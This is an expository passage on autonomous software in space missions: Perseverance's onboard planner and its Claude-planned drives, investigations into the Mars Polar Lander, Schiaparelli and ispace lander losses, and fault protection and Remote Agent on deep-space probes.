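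PIXL, an X-ray instrument on Perseverance's arm, makes a similar choice on a much smaller scale. A typical scan covers 5 by 7 millimetres of rock in 2,337 steps and takes about 10 hours. The instrument spends 10 seconds at each point, which is too short to detect faint traces, but the rover doesn't have time for a longer look at every point. People set aside 22.5 minutes, enough for 45 extra looks of 30 seconds each, and the software chooses where to take them.

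To do this, it reduces each X-ray spectrum to 22 numbers, one for each of 22 energy bands, which together form a vector ψ. Scientists prepare rules in advance, each with a vector w for the kind of mineral they want to find. The instrument takes a longer look if

(w · ψ) ÷ (|w| |ψ|) > β

The left side measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and β is a threshold that the scientists choose. Total measuring time at a selected point rises from 10 to 40 seconds, which doubles the signal quality because quality grows with the square root of time. Lawson and colleagues reran old Mars data through a copy of the software on Earth, and it made exactly the same choices as the rover had, so scientists can check how a new rule would have behaved before they send it.

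### The Onboard Planner

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that for more than two years after landing, Perseverance started its activities at times set on Earth. Fixed times waste part of the day because nobody can predict exactly how long an activity will take on Mars. If one runs late, it can prevent the next from running, along with everything that depends on it. Planners therefore allowed enough spare time that this happened in fewer than one plan in 100. Gaines and colleagues cite a study of Curiosity in which activities finished more than 20 per cent early on average. The rover then stayed awake, using battery power, until the next start time.

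The Onboard Planner took over on 5 October 2023. NASA had tested a forerunner called Remote Agent on a space probe for about two days in 1999, but Perseverance's planner is the first to run on another planet. People still choose the activities and give each one a priority, an expected duration and a window of permitted times. They can also make one activity depend on others. For example, photographs of a new parking place might require the drive to have ended, even in a fault. Another activity might require the one before it to have succeeded.

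The planner builds a timetable by taking the activities in order of priority. For each, it looks for times when the activity's window is open, the necessary instruments are free and any conditions about other activities are met. It then checks whether there is time to warm up the hardware and whether the battery will last. If so, it schedules the activity; otherwise it leaves the activity out. The planner schedules *without backtracking*, which means it will not move or delete a scheduled activity to make room for one it considers later in the same run.

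This can produce a poor timetable. Suppose activity A can start at 10:00 or 12:00, B can start only at 10:00, and the two cannot run together. If A has the higher priority and the planner puts it at 10:00, it has to leave B out, even though both would fit with A at 12:00. The designers accepted this because searching through all the alternatives could take too long. The rover's main computer runs at 133 megahertz and also handles more important tasks, such as protecting the rover from faults. People can often avoid the problem by changing the priorities before the uplink. In this example, giving B the higher priority would make room for both.

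Heating makes the timetable more complicated. Motors and some instruments must be warmed before use and kept warm until they finish. Warming takes longer in the cold morning than around midday. Two activities that use the same heated part can share the heating if they run close together. To keep the calculation short, the planner divides the day into ten-minute blocks and treats the temperature within each block as constant.

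The battery also limits what the rover can do. A small nuclear generator charges it steadily, but the rover uses more power than the generator supplies whenever it is awake, so it sleeps to recharge. The planner decides when the rover sleeps and wakes, and tracks how much charge would remain after each new activity. Waldram gives 40 per cent as the minimum charge for planning long drives.

The planner makes a new timetable when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and about once an hour while the rover is awake. It also makes one if an activity fails, misses its start, or ends much earlier or later than expected. Because each run takes time, activities about to start stay fixed while the planner runs. A second program handles small changes without a new timetable, by starting an activity a little early or delaying it until a motor is warm enough.

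### An activity that ends early

Suppose the rover wakes at 10:00 with its battery at 80 per cent and may not go below 40. Staying awake costs 1 percentage point every 5 minutes, and running a heater costs another point every 10 minutes. Only one activity can run at a time. The plan contains three, in order of priority:

- Photographing a rock, which should take an hour.
- A one-hour measurement with the arm, whose motors need half an hour of warming first and must stay warm throughout.
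- A 40-minute film of dust devils, which is optional and must end by 12:40.

The planner schedules the photographs first and the arm measurement after them. By noon the rover will have used 24 points of battery charge to stay awake for 120 minutes and 9 to run the heater for 90 minutes, leaving 47 per cent. The film would use another 8 points and bring the battery down to 39 per cent, so the planner leaves it out.

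But the photographs are finished at 10:20, and the planner makes a new timetable.

| | Original timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10:00–11:00 | 10:00–10:20 |
| Warming the arm | 10:30–11:00 | 10:20–10:50 |
| Arm measurement | 11:00–12:00 | 10:50–11:50 |
| Charge after the measurement | 47% | 49% |
| Film | No room: 39% at the end | 11:50–12:30, 41% at the end |

The photographs ended 40 minutes early, but the arm starts only 10 minutes sooner because its motors need half an hour to warm up. Starting earlier saves 2 percentage points of battery charge, just enough for the film. A rover with fixed start times would have waited until 11:00 and had too little charge left for the film. If the arm were warmer than expected and needed only 20 minutes of heating, the measurement could start at 10:40 and leave the battery at 52 per cent.

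### Results since 2023

By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, according to Chien's 2025 talk. It had made a timetable 10,688 times and carried out 11,864 activities requested by people. Under its control the rover drove 17.4 kilometres, took more than 105,000 pictures and drilled eight rock cores. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), the summary of an October 2026 keynote, lists totals up to December 2025 of more than 400 plans, 700 sols, 12,000 activities and 20 kilometres. On average, the rover changes its timetable 16 times per sol, while people send a new plan about every 1.7 sols.

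These totals show that the planner is reliable, but they don't measure its benefit, because the rover would have driven and drilled under the old system too. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s* (2026) reports that a 2026 paper put the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 per cent. An earlier, informal count by Chien's group fits with this. Over more than 300 sols, the rover carried out 96 per cent of its optional activities, which added 7.7 per cent to the number of activities it would otherwise have completed. Chien considers another effect more valuable. If the battery is fuller at the end of a sol, the rover less often has to spend the next one recharging and finishes its main work sooner.

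Some of the saved energy still goes to waste. In the first months, the rover could not store about 20 per cent of it because of limits on how far the battery could charge. Planners on Earth also estimate power use cautiously, so they may leave out an activity the battery could have supported. Optional activities partly solve this, since the rover can decide whether to do them based on the battery's actual charge.

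### How the team came to trust it

A planner that can rearrange a day in thousands of ways is hard to test, because nobody can run every possible day in advance. JPL's engineers first checked whether the program would always finish. They showed that every part of it works through a limited amount of input. One part originally used repeated approximation to find the right moment to start heating, and they replaced this with a table lookup, which always takes the same time. They also derived a formula for the computing work, whose fastest-growing term rises with the cube of the number of activities. Doubling the number of activities can therefore take about eight times as much work. The proof shows that the planner will always finish, but not that its timetable will be safe.

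Most of the evidence for safety came from functional tests, which check one ability at a time. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, describes tests of 154 requirements on a simulated rover that ran six times faster than real time. In one test, an engineer deliberately made an activity fail. The planner correctly dropped another activity that depended on it and continued with two later ones that didn't. The team also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars to see how the new software would have handled them. The campaign uncovered 57 anomalies, and several of the serious ones concerned heating. The engineers either corrected the software or gave operators a rule for avoiding the problem.

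Between May and July 2023, the Perseverance team ran three trials of the planner on Mars. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities that moved nothing. It started some early and some late, and cut off one that ran too long. The second trial added radio sessions, sleeping and waking, and heating, but no real work. In the third, the planner ran a full sol of real engineering and science. The whole team then rehearsed with the rover's twin on Earth, using the results of one simulated sol to plan the next. More than 150 staff took a course that lasted over ten hours.

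The first version that went into regular use could move activities earlier or later but mostly had to keep them in order. The rover saved energy by finishing early and going to sleep. In the example above, it would have gone to sleep at 11:50 instead of noon and made no film. Only the second version could add optional activities and change the order more freely. Some functions that the programmers had written never went into use, because the team judged that the benefits would not justify the work of testing them and changing procedures.

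The team can also return to fixed start times, as it did during the solar conjunction of November 2023 and again for a software update, but no fault in the planner has made this necessary. According to Waldram, the mission recorded 159 problems of all kinds between October 2023 and early 2025. Of these, 25 involved the new way of planning, and people on Earth caught most of them. That is a good record for software with so much freedom, although it operates within strict limits.

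The planner can change the times of the scientists' activities, and it can also leave an activity out. Waldram's team was therefore almost right when, introducing the planner, it assured the scientists that only the times would change and that they would keep control of the content. A delay early in the day can also push a drive past its latest permitted start. People guard against this by setting a time at which the earlier activity must stop.

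### The routes that Claude planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes them as the first drives on another world planned by generative AI. Claude ran on Earth and did work that rover planners normally do before commands are sent to the rover.

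JPL's engineers gave Claude orbital images, data on slopes, and material from their years of driving experience. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, and criticised and revised its own work. It wrote the commands in the language that the rover planners use. The engineers ran them through the mission's usual simulation, which predicts the rover's position and checks more than 500,000 variables for signs of trouble.

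The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made small changes, according to Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet*. They divided the route more finely where it passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. JPL's announcement says that Claude planned the drives "without the input of human route planners" and used the same images that they rely on. By Anthropic's account, neither statement is quite true of the final route.

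Claude chose the general route from overhead images, but AutoNav still drove the rover between waypoints and avoided the rocks its cameras found. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a boulder, the rover would have looked for a way around it or stopped. AutoNav is less help against soft sand, which is where the engineers made their correction.

As always, the last human decision was to approve the route before the uplink. Claude could change how much work that approval takes. The engineers estimate that it would halve the time needed to plan a route, which would help a shrinking team. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the group that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the group could replace only 40 per cent of them because of budget cuts. But two closely supervised drives are too few to show how often Claude would miss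 something that the reviewers also miss.

### What stayed with Earth

Perseverance loses track of its exact position as it drives because small errors in measuring its movement add up. People usually correct this by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit. That takes a full exchange between Earth and Mars, which limits how far the rover can go on its own, as Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains. The rover has begun to do the matching itself. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, it compared five pairs of pictures with a stored map and corrected its position. It used a fast commercial computer that originally served as the radio base for the Ingenuity helicopter. Radiation has damaged some of that computer's memory, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only if two runs agree.

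Work with the arm depends much more on people, who check on Earth whether a planned movement would make the arm or its bulky head of tools hit the ground. In February 2025, scientists wanted to examine the powder around a fresh drill hole, which had piled up in a cone about 3 centimetres high. The instrument had to face the surface squarely and keep its distance accurate to within half a millimetre. Tilting it to face the side of the cone would often have made other tools on the head hit the ground. So the operators had the rover flatten the pile with a metal plate meant for detecting contact, photographed the result, and chose a spot well away from the hole. The job took several sols.

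The rover can stop its arm when the force on it is too high, but it can't tell whether that force matters. In December 2021 it halted the arm because a sideways force was 1 newton over the limit, about the weight of an apple on Earth. Engineers found that the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature, and they raised the limit. Drilling also requires judgements that the rover could not make. In March 2025 the operators knew that a rock was too uneven for their guidelines, but the scientists wanted it enough to take the risk. The drill's supports slipped, and the attempt failed. The first attempt to collect a core, in 2021, had failed because the rock was so brittle that it crumbled to powder (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026, *Planetary Exploration 3.0*).

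Loose ground causes the longest interruptions. In the autumn of 2024, Perseverance tried to climb a hill of 15 to 20 degrees that had looked easy in the pictures. Its wheels slipped so much that one drive after another stopped early. The planners noticed rocks poking out of the northern side, guessed that the ground there would be firmer, and had the rover drive there across the slope, sometimes backwards. At a later site, slip exceeded 94 per cent, so a metre of wheel movement carried the rover less than 6 centimetres, and the scientists gave up on the rocks they had hoped to reach.

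People sometimes have to override the rover's protections as well. That November, it stopped on ground so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track and could no longer detect whether the rover was moving. The planners judged from earlier drives that the ground was firm, so they switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. By design, the rover should be able to free itself even if its wheels spin in place for that distance. After 26 metres, it reached ground with enough features to track.

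Opportunity needed far more help in 2005, when it drove into a sand ripple and buried its wheels. Engineers at JPL mixed a similar sand, put a test rover in it, and tested ways to escape before they sent any commands. The wheels then turned enough for 192 metres of normal driving before the rover had moved one metre. It took 39 sols to get free. Four years later its twin, Spirit, got stuck in sand and never drove again.

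The signal delay accounts for very little of those 39 sols. The engineers spent most of the time experimenting and moving the rover in cautious steps. They could take that long because a stuck rover with enough power loses only time while it waits.

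## Landings that nobody on Earth can correct

Unlike a rover stuck in sand, a descending lander can't wait for help from Earth. People approve the landing in advance, and onboard software carries it out. If the software goes wrong, there is usually no second attempt. Investigations into three lost landers show how such errors develop.

### A seven-minute descent and an eleven-minute delay

Perseverance was about 204 million kilometres from Earth when it landed on Mars on 18 February 2021. Its signals took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to arrive, SciTechDaily reported. According to Spaceflight Now's *What to expect during Perseverance's landing on Mars* (2021), controllers expected to receive the signal for atmospheric entry at 3:48 p.m. Eastern time and the signal for landing at 3:55. The rover had therefore been on the ground for about four minutes when controllers learned that its descent had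 begun.

The last human decision came even earlier, because an order had to leave Earth by about 3:32 p.m. to arrive before touchdown. The spacecraft reached the atmosphere four minutes after that deadline, and the newest data controllers had at 3:32 showed it still coasting through space.

*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a Mars landing as taking less time than a signal needs to reach Earth. This was true for Perseverance, but it depends on how far Mars is from Earth. When Mars is nearest, controllers would see the first half of a seven-minute descent before the spacecraft landed. A signal's round trip would still take 6 minutes and 12 seconds, so they could correct only problems that arose in the first 48 seconds.

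### Mars Polar Lander: a false signal from a leg

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was not designed to send data during its descent because the project had a very tight budget and paid only for what would directly help it land safely. JPL's *Report on the Loss of Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2* (2000) therefore relied on tests and program code, and concluded that the engines had probably stopped 40 metres above the ground.

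Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the surface. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they could tip the lander over. The software therefore read each sensor 100 times per second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, 4 minutes and 13 seconds after entry. In tests, the jolt of unfolding caused a false signal from the sensors that typically lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more covers two readings, so the software would have recorded a touchdown and kept that record after the signal ended.

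Nothing would have happened for the next 63 seconds, because the software could not stop the engines until the radar measured a height of 40 metres. The software would then have checked whether any sensor was already signalling contact, which would mean that the sensor was broken. The false signal would have ended long before, so the sensor would have passed. With a touchdown on record from a sensor that seemed healthy, the software would have shut down the engines while the lander was falling at 13 metres per second. The lander would have hit the ground about 2.3 seconds later at 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4 metres per second.

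The designers had assumed that a faulty sensor would stay faulty. They had tested the software with a sensor that was permanently on, which it correctly ignored, but never with a brief false signal. One extra line of code, which cleared the record before each new reading, would have prevented the error. Engineers added it to the software for the next lander.

Several people had come close to finding the mistake. A test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, but two weeks later the software reviewers went through the code without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. Engineers also left out a rule against using the sensors until the lander was just above the ground when they copied the mission's requirements into the software requirements. In June 1998, a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired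 incorrectly. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the feet to check it, but did not unfold the legs again.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the manufacturer's description of the software reassured them. The error came to light when an engineer testing the next lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down too soon.

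JPL's investigators had the next lander's legs unfolded twice in Mars-like cold. Each time, at least one sensor gave a false signal long enough to stop the engines. They had little doubt that a false signal had caused the loss, but without data from the descent they could not rule out six other causes, such as a landing on a steep slope.

### Schiaparelli: a height below the ground

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), sent data as it descended on 19 October 2016, so the inquiry could reconstruct the failure almost second by second. The times below come from Tolker-Nielsen (2017), *ExoMars 2016*, and the first two heights come from ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016).

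| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute deploys at 12 km. About a second later, the rotation sensor reaches its limit |
| 14:46:03 | The heat shield drops away at 7.8 km |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The parachute and rear shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
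| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The software tracked the lander's tilt by adding up measurements of how fast the lander was turning. When the parachute inflated, the lander swung so violently that the rotation sensor reached the highest rate it could measure and set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated the tilt as if the lander were turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth.

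Engineers expected the flag to clear after 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer. At 150 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds of false rotation would add an error of about 2 degrees, while 1.1 seconds would add 165 degrees. The actual error was about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down.

This did no harm until the radar switched on. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software used the estimated tilt θ to convert this into a height h:

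h = r · cos θ

For a lander hanging straight down, θ is zero and the height equals the distance. If θ is 165 degrees, its cosine is −0.97, so a lander 4 kilometres above the ground would appear to be 3.9 kilometres below it.

The software detected that the radar and the other measurements disagreed. Its designers had considered only one explanation, a radar fault. They knew the lander could not land without radar, so they programmed the software to use the radar data anyway if the disagreement lasted more than five seconds. The software combined the radar's correct distance with the false tilt and calculated a height far below ground. That was lower than the height for releasing the parachute, so it released the parachute.

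The thrusters were meant to stop when the lander had little energy left. Per kilogram, that energy is

E = ½v² + g · h

where v is the speed and g is Martian gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared. At a true height of 3.7 kilometres, the false tilt made the second term about −13,000 joules. Even at the speed of the final crash, the first term would have been only about 11,000. The total was therefore below the limit from the start, and the thrusters ran for their minimum of 3 seconds. The plan was for 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

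The estimated tilt was wrongly assumed to be reliable. Tolker-Nielsen's board thought the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds, and that the other weaknesses might then never have been discovered. One of these was the parachute simulation, which left out some of the violent motion that occurs at twice the speed of sound. NASA's more detailed model produced many cases in which the sensor would have reached its limit. A drop test that the project cancelled would not have revealed the problem, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

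### ispace: a correct reading rejected

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, after the software made nearly the opposite choice. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres at 12:40 a.m. Japanese time on 26 April 2023 and was due to land about an hour later. It passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the edge of a crater, which Mehta identifies as Atlas in *Moon Monday #129*. The measured altitude jumped, correctly, because the ground below had dropped.

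The software rejected altimeter readings that differed too much from its own estimate, so that a broken altimeter could not disrupt the landing. According to ispace (2023), it treated the jump in the readings as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was upright and moving at less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At 1 metre per second, it would have needed about 83 minutes to reach the ground. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell.

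The software's designers had assumed that a large, sudden disagreement meant a broken altimeter, which is a reasonable rule over level ground. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The company later modified the software and chose the next approach route more carefully, its chief technology officer said in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*, but the second lander also crashed.

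### How Perseverance found a safe spot

Perseverance used *terrain-relative navigation* to correct its estimated position during descent by comparing pictures of the ground with a stored map. Navigation from Earth can locate a spacecraft quite well just before it enters the atmosphere, but NASA explains that the error is too large for a precise landing by the time the spacecraft is 3 kilometres above the surface. According to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), Perseverance's system could reduce a position error of up to 3,200 metres to 40 metres as the lander descended from 4,200 to 2,000 metres.

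After the heat shield dropped away, a downward-pointing camera began photographing the ground. The software first looked for a few large landmarks that matched the map. After three successful comparisons, it switched to smaller patches and looked for at least 20 matches in each picture. It used these matches and measurements of the lander's motion to calculate the lander's position.

During the descent, a second program calculated where the lander would come down and compared the place with a map of hazards. It then chose the safest spot the lander had enough fuel to reach, and the engines flew the lander there. People had prepared the map before launch, using orbital images to mark cliffs, rocks and dunes that a rover could not escape.

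*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance* (Zheng, Shamah and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rover landed 5 metres from the chosen spot, while the requirement was 60 metres. *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (Chen, Casoliva and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers had predicted an error of 33 metres shortly before the landing. These figures measure how accurately the lander reached its target, not how safe the target was, which depended on the hazard map.

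JPL (2021) says the new system's connection to the older landing software "does no harm", because the lander could still land without the new system. If the map matching had failed, the lander could have made a controlled landing but might have come down among the hazards that covered much of the site. The method also needs a good map of the site, whereas DART, a NASA probe that struck an asteroid in 2022, had to recognise a target that nobody had seen up close.

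### Could a person have stepped in?

With an instant link, a controller would have had 63 seconds to save Mars Polar Lander after the false touchdown signal. The lander was still more than a kilometre up, so the recorded touchdown was obviously wrong, but it was only one value in the computer's memory. Controllers would have seen it only if someone had decided beforehand to display it, and anyone who had thought of that would probably have corrected the code. Once the engines stopped, a controller would have had 2.3 seconds, which is too short to understand the problem and restart them.

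Schiaparelli is a better case for human control. About 85 seconds passed between the rotation sensor's error and the release of the parachute, with the radar on for the last 30. A controller who saw a height of several kilometres below ground while the radar was still receiving echoes from the surface could have recognised that something was badly wrong. To save the lander, they would also have needed a command ready to discard the false tilt. None of this was possible from Earth, because both the 63 and the 85 seconds are shorter than the light time to Mars even at its nearest.

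ispace's controllers had a link with a round trip of about 2.6 seconds, and it didn't save their lander. The descent appeared to go as expected until the scheduled landing time, although the software had already rejected the altimeter by then. To intervene, they would have had to recognise the jump as the crater's edge and order the software to accept the altimeter again before the lander used up its fuel. The signal delay would have taken up very little of that time. The harder part was seeing that a landing that looked normal had gone wrong.

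In the last moments of a landing, even a delay of seconds rules out human help. If a lander's engines stopped when it was 40 metres above the Moon and falling at 13 metres per second, it would hit the ground 2.6 seconds later. A signal takes that long to travel to Earth and back, so even a controller who reacted instantly would be too late.

### Cross-checks and tests

Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended that landing software check whether its results are physically possible. For example, a height cannot be negative, and a falling lander cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity allows. The board also wanted fallback modes for when a check fails. It thought Schiaparelli might still have landed if its software had used the radar to recalculate the lander's tilt.

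Another of the board's proposed checks looks for sudden changes in altitude, such as a drop from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within a second. It would have caught Schiaparelli's error, but it resembles the rule that made ispace's software reject a working altimeter. When two measurements disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one to reject. Negative heights are impossible anywhere, but a jump of 3 kilometres is normal at the edge of a deep crater. A check for jumps therefore needs to account for the terrain, and the software needs a way to start using a rejected sensor again.

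JPL's investigators put more weight on testing. They wanted engineers to repeat any important test after correcting a fault in its setup, and to feed brief false signals into the software. They said testers should assume that the program contains an error and look for conditions that would make it fail, and that hardware specialists should attend reviews of software that uses their equipment. They also recommended that the next lander send data during its descent. The data could not save that lander, but would help engineers find the cause of a crash.

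Unlike Perseverance's Onboard Planner, landing software can't be tested on Mars before it is used, so engineers depend heavily on simulations, which can repeat the designers' mistakes. Schiaparelli's main contractor had itself written the simulated version of the rotation sensor. Tolker-Nielsen's board recommended that the sensor's manufacturer write it instead, and that the manufacturer formally check the simulation whoever writes it.

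## Probes that handle their own faults

A lander with a fault has minutes at most, but a probe coasting between planets can usually wait for help from Earth. Some faults, however, do their damage before help can arrive. If a thruster sticks open and starts turning a probe near Pluto, the probe's antenna will point away from Earth hours before anyone there could know. Engineers therefore install *fault protection*, onboard software that detects failures and responds to them. On most probes, it only has to keep the spacecraft alive and reachable until people can diagnose and repair the fault.

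### Monitors, stored responses and safe mode

Fault protection consists mainly of monitors and stored responses. A monitor compares a measurement, such as a voltage or temperature, with a limit. It often waits for several bad readings in a row, because a single one may be noise. It then triggers a response that engineers wrote in advance, such as switching to a spare part. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in July 2015, has about 170 such rules, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023).

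One of its monitors checks for a regular "heartbeat" signal from the main computer. If the heartbeat stops, the software switches control to the backup computer without first working out what went wrong.

A critical fault puts the probe into *safe mode*, in which it stops its planned work, protects itself and waits for commands from Earth. In safe mode, New Horizons points its antenna at Earth and spins at five turns per minute, which keeps the antenna steady without constant thruster firings. If it loses track of Earth's position, it points the antenna at the Sun, which its sensors can find directly. Seen from Pluto, Earth is never more than about 2 degrees from the Sun, so a command can still reach the probe.

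A broken radio receiver is harder to detect, because the probe also receives nothing when Earth isn't transmitting. Probes handle this case with a *command-loss timer*, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries other equipment, such as a spare receiver.

The timer must be longer than any planned silence. A ten-day timer would make a healthy Mars spacecraft start swapping radios during the two-week silence at solar conjunction. A 30-day timer avoids that, but if the receiver failed just after a command, the probe would be unable to receive commands for a month before it tried the spare.

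Engineers who rely on safe mode assume that stopping does no harm and that controllers on Earth will eventually make contact. Both are usually true on a long cruise. But the mission loses time, since a probe in safe mode does none of its planned science. Doyle, a JPL researcher, wrote in 1997 that when a spacecraft stops in this way, "the mission itself goes on hold as well".

### When a probe has to carry on

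A probe can't pause a flyby while it waits for instructions from Earth. New Horizons passed Pluto at nearly 14 kilometres per second and could not turn back. A signal took 8 hours and 49 minutes to travel to Earth and back. If the probe had stopped observing at its closest approach and waited for help, it would have travelled about 440,000 kilometres, further than from Earth to the Moon, before a reply could arrive.

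The team therefore gave the probe an *encounter mode* for the nine days around the flyby. During the cruise, a serious fault would suspend the command sequence and put the probe into safe mode. *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, by Rogers and Flanigan, explains that in encounter mode the software would instead keep the sequence running and save as many observations as it could. A computer restart took about seven minutes, so the team scheduled every essential observation at least twice, more than seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not spoil both attempts. If the command to leave encounter mode failed, a timer would end the mode and make safe mode available again.

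People made the main choices before the flyby. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, describes two versions of the flyby sequence. In the second, the probe would point its dish antenna forward for four hours as a shield against dust. The team searched the approach pictures for hazards, found none, and by 2 July had chosen the normal version.

After that, controllers could still move the observations earlier or later by up to 450 seconds by changing a stored number. They needed about 12 hours between receiving new pictures and the first chance to send a change. They never sent one because the expected error was within the limits. The probe arrived 88 seconds early. It was out of contact for the 22 hours around its closest approach because it could not point its instruments at Pluto and its antenna at Earth at the same time.

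### Remote Agent: a probe that made new plans

Encounter mode can only continue a plan that people have written. Remote Agent, the forerunner of Perseverance's Onboard Planner, could write a new plan when a fault made the old one unusable. NASA tested it in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe built to try out new technology. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the software's three main parts.

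- The *planner* turned a list of goals from Earth into a timetable.
- The *executive* broke each activity into commands, sent them to the spacecraft's systems and checked the results.
- The diagnosis program, Livingstone, compared measurements with a model of how each part should behave and suggested repairs.

If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan from the planner. The Onboard Planner, by comparison, leaves the diagnosis to people.

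A model lets the software weigh several explanations of the same measurements. Suppose an indicator shows that a camera is off just after a command to switch it on, but the camera is drawing its normal current. Either the indicator has failed, or both the switch and the current sensor have. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the second explanation has about a 1 in a million chance. The first is about 1,000 times more likely, so the software can ignore the indicator. Schiaparelli's landing software allowed for only one explanation when its measurements disagreed.

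The team had planned a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day test. Deep Space 1's managers wanted the camera left on and had to keep the probe on course for an asteroid, so the team cut the six-day test to two days. On 6 May, an unrelated problem put the probe into safe mode. Full recovery took about a week, and the team had to skip the 12-hour trial.

During the experiment, engineers simulated faults that looked real to Remote Agent. When a camera switch seemed to be stuck on, the planner made a new plan that left the camera running. Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped communicating and ignored a sensor that gave false readings. When a thruster valve seemed to be stuck shut, it switched to a way of steering that did not need that thruster.

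### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, some 20 hours later, engineers realised it had not switched off the ion engine on time. Two of the executive's tasks were waiting for signals from each other, a condition called a *deadlock*.

The error was in how one task went to sleep. The task checked a counter to see whether any new signal had arrived and, if the counter had not changed, slept until the next signal. On the probe, a signal arrived between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it and stayed asleep. The other task could not send another signal until the first one woke it, so neither could continue. The fix was to make the check and the sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt.

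Deep Space 1 was about 96 million kilometres away, so a signal's round trip took less than 11 minutes. Waiting was also safe, because even at full thrust, an extra hour of the ion engine would have changed the probe's speed by only about 0.7 metres per second. The engineers sent the executive simple commands to find out what it was doing, then ended the run. They could have shut Remote Agent down at any time with one command, which had helped to persuade the project's managers to allow the experiment.

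By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the error and written a correction. Overnight, they designed and tested a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 per cent of the experiment's objectives. The managers approved the new run but refused the correction, because nobody had tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. That seems sensible, since the team also had a procedure ready in case the deadlock did recur.

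On Friday the deadlock did not recur, but other software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up. Its record of the spacecraft was then inaccurate, though this turned out to be harmless. The title of JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) is accurate, but the objectives were to demonstrate a list of abilities, such as replanning after a failure, and did not require Remote Agent to run for two days without help.

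More than 300 hours of ordinary testing on one of JPL's test systems had not revealed the deadlock. If the timing that causes it occurs once in 5,000 attempts, the chance that 3,000 attempts would all go well is (1 − 1/5,000)^3,000, or about 55 per cent. The odds may also differ between a test system and the probe, because small differences in the running software change the timing.

A *model checker* avoids this reliance on luck by going through every order in which the tasks in a simplified program could run. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe using one on part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took them about 12 person-weeks, and each check then took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors. One of these, a gap between checking for a signal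 and going to sleep, was the same mistake that later stopped the experiment, and they proposed the same remedy for it.

The programmers repeated the mistake in another part of the executive that they wrote after the checking had finished. Nobody checked the new code this way, because the 1997 work was a trial of the method and had no budget to cover the whole program.

After the flight, Havelund's group spent a weekend looking for the error without being told where it was, and found it by Sunday. But they knew that two programs had failed to exchange signals properly, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. Their success shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but the original five errors are better evidence that it can find problems nobody suspects.

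### New Horizons, ten days before Pluto

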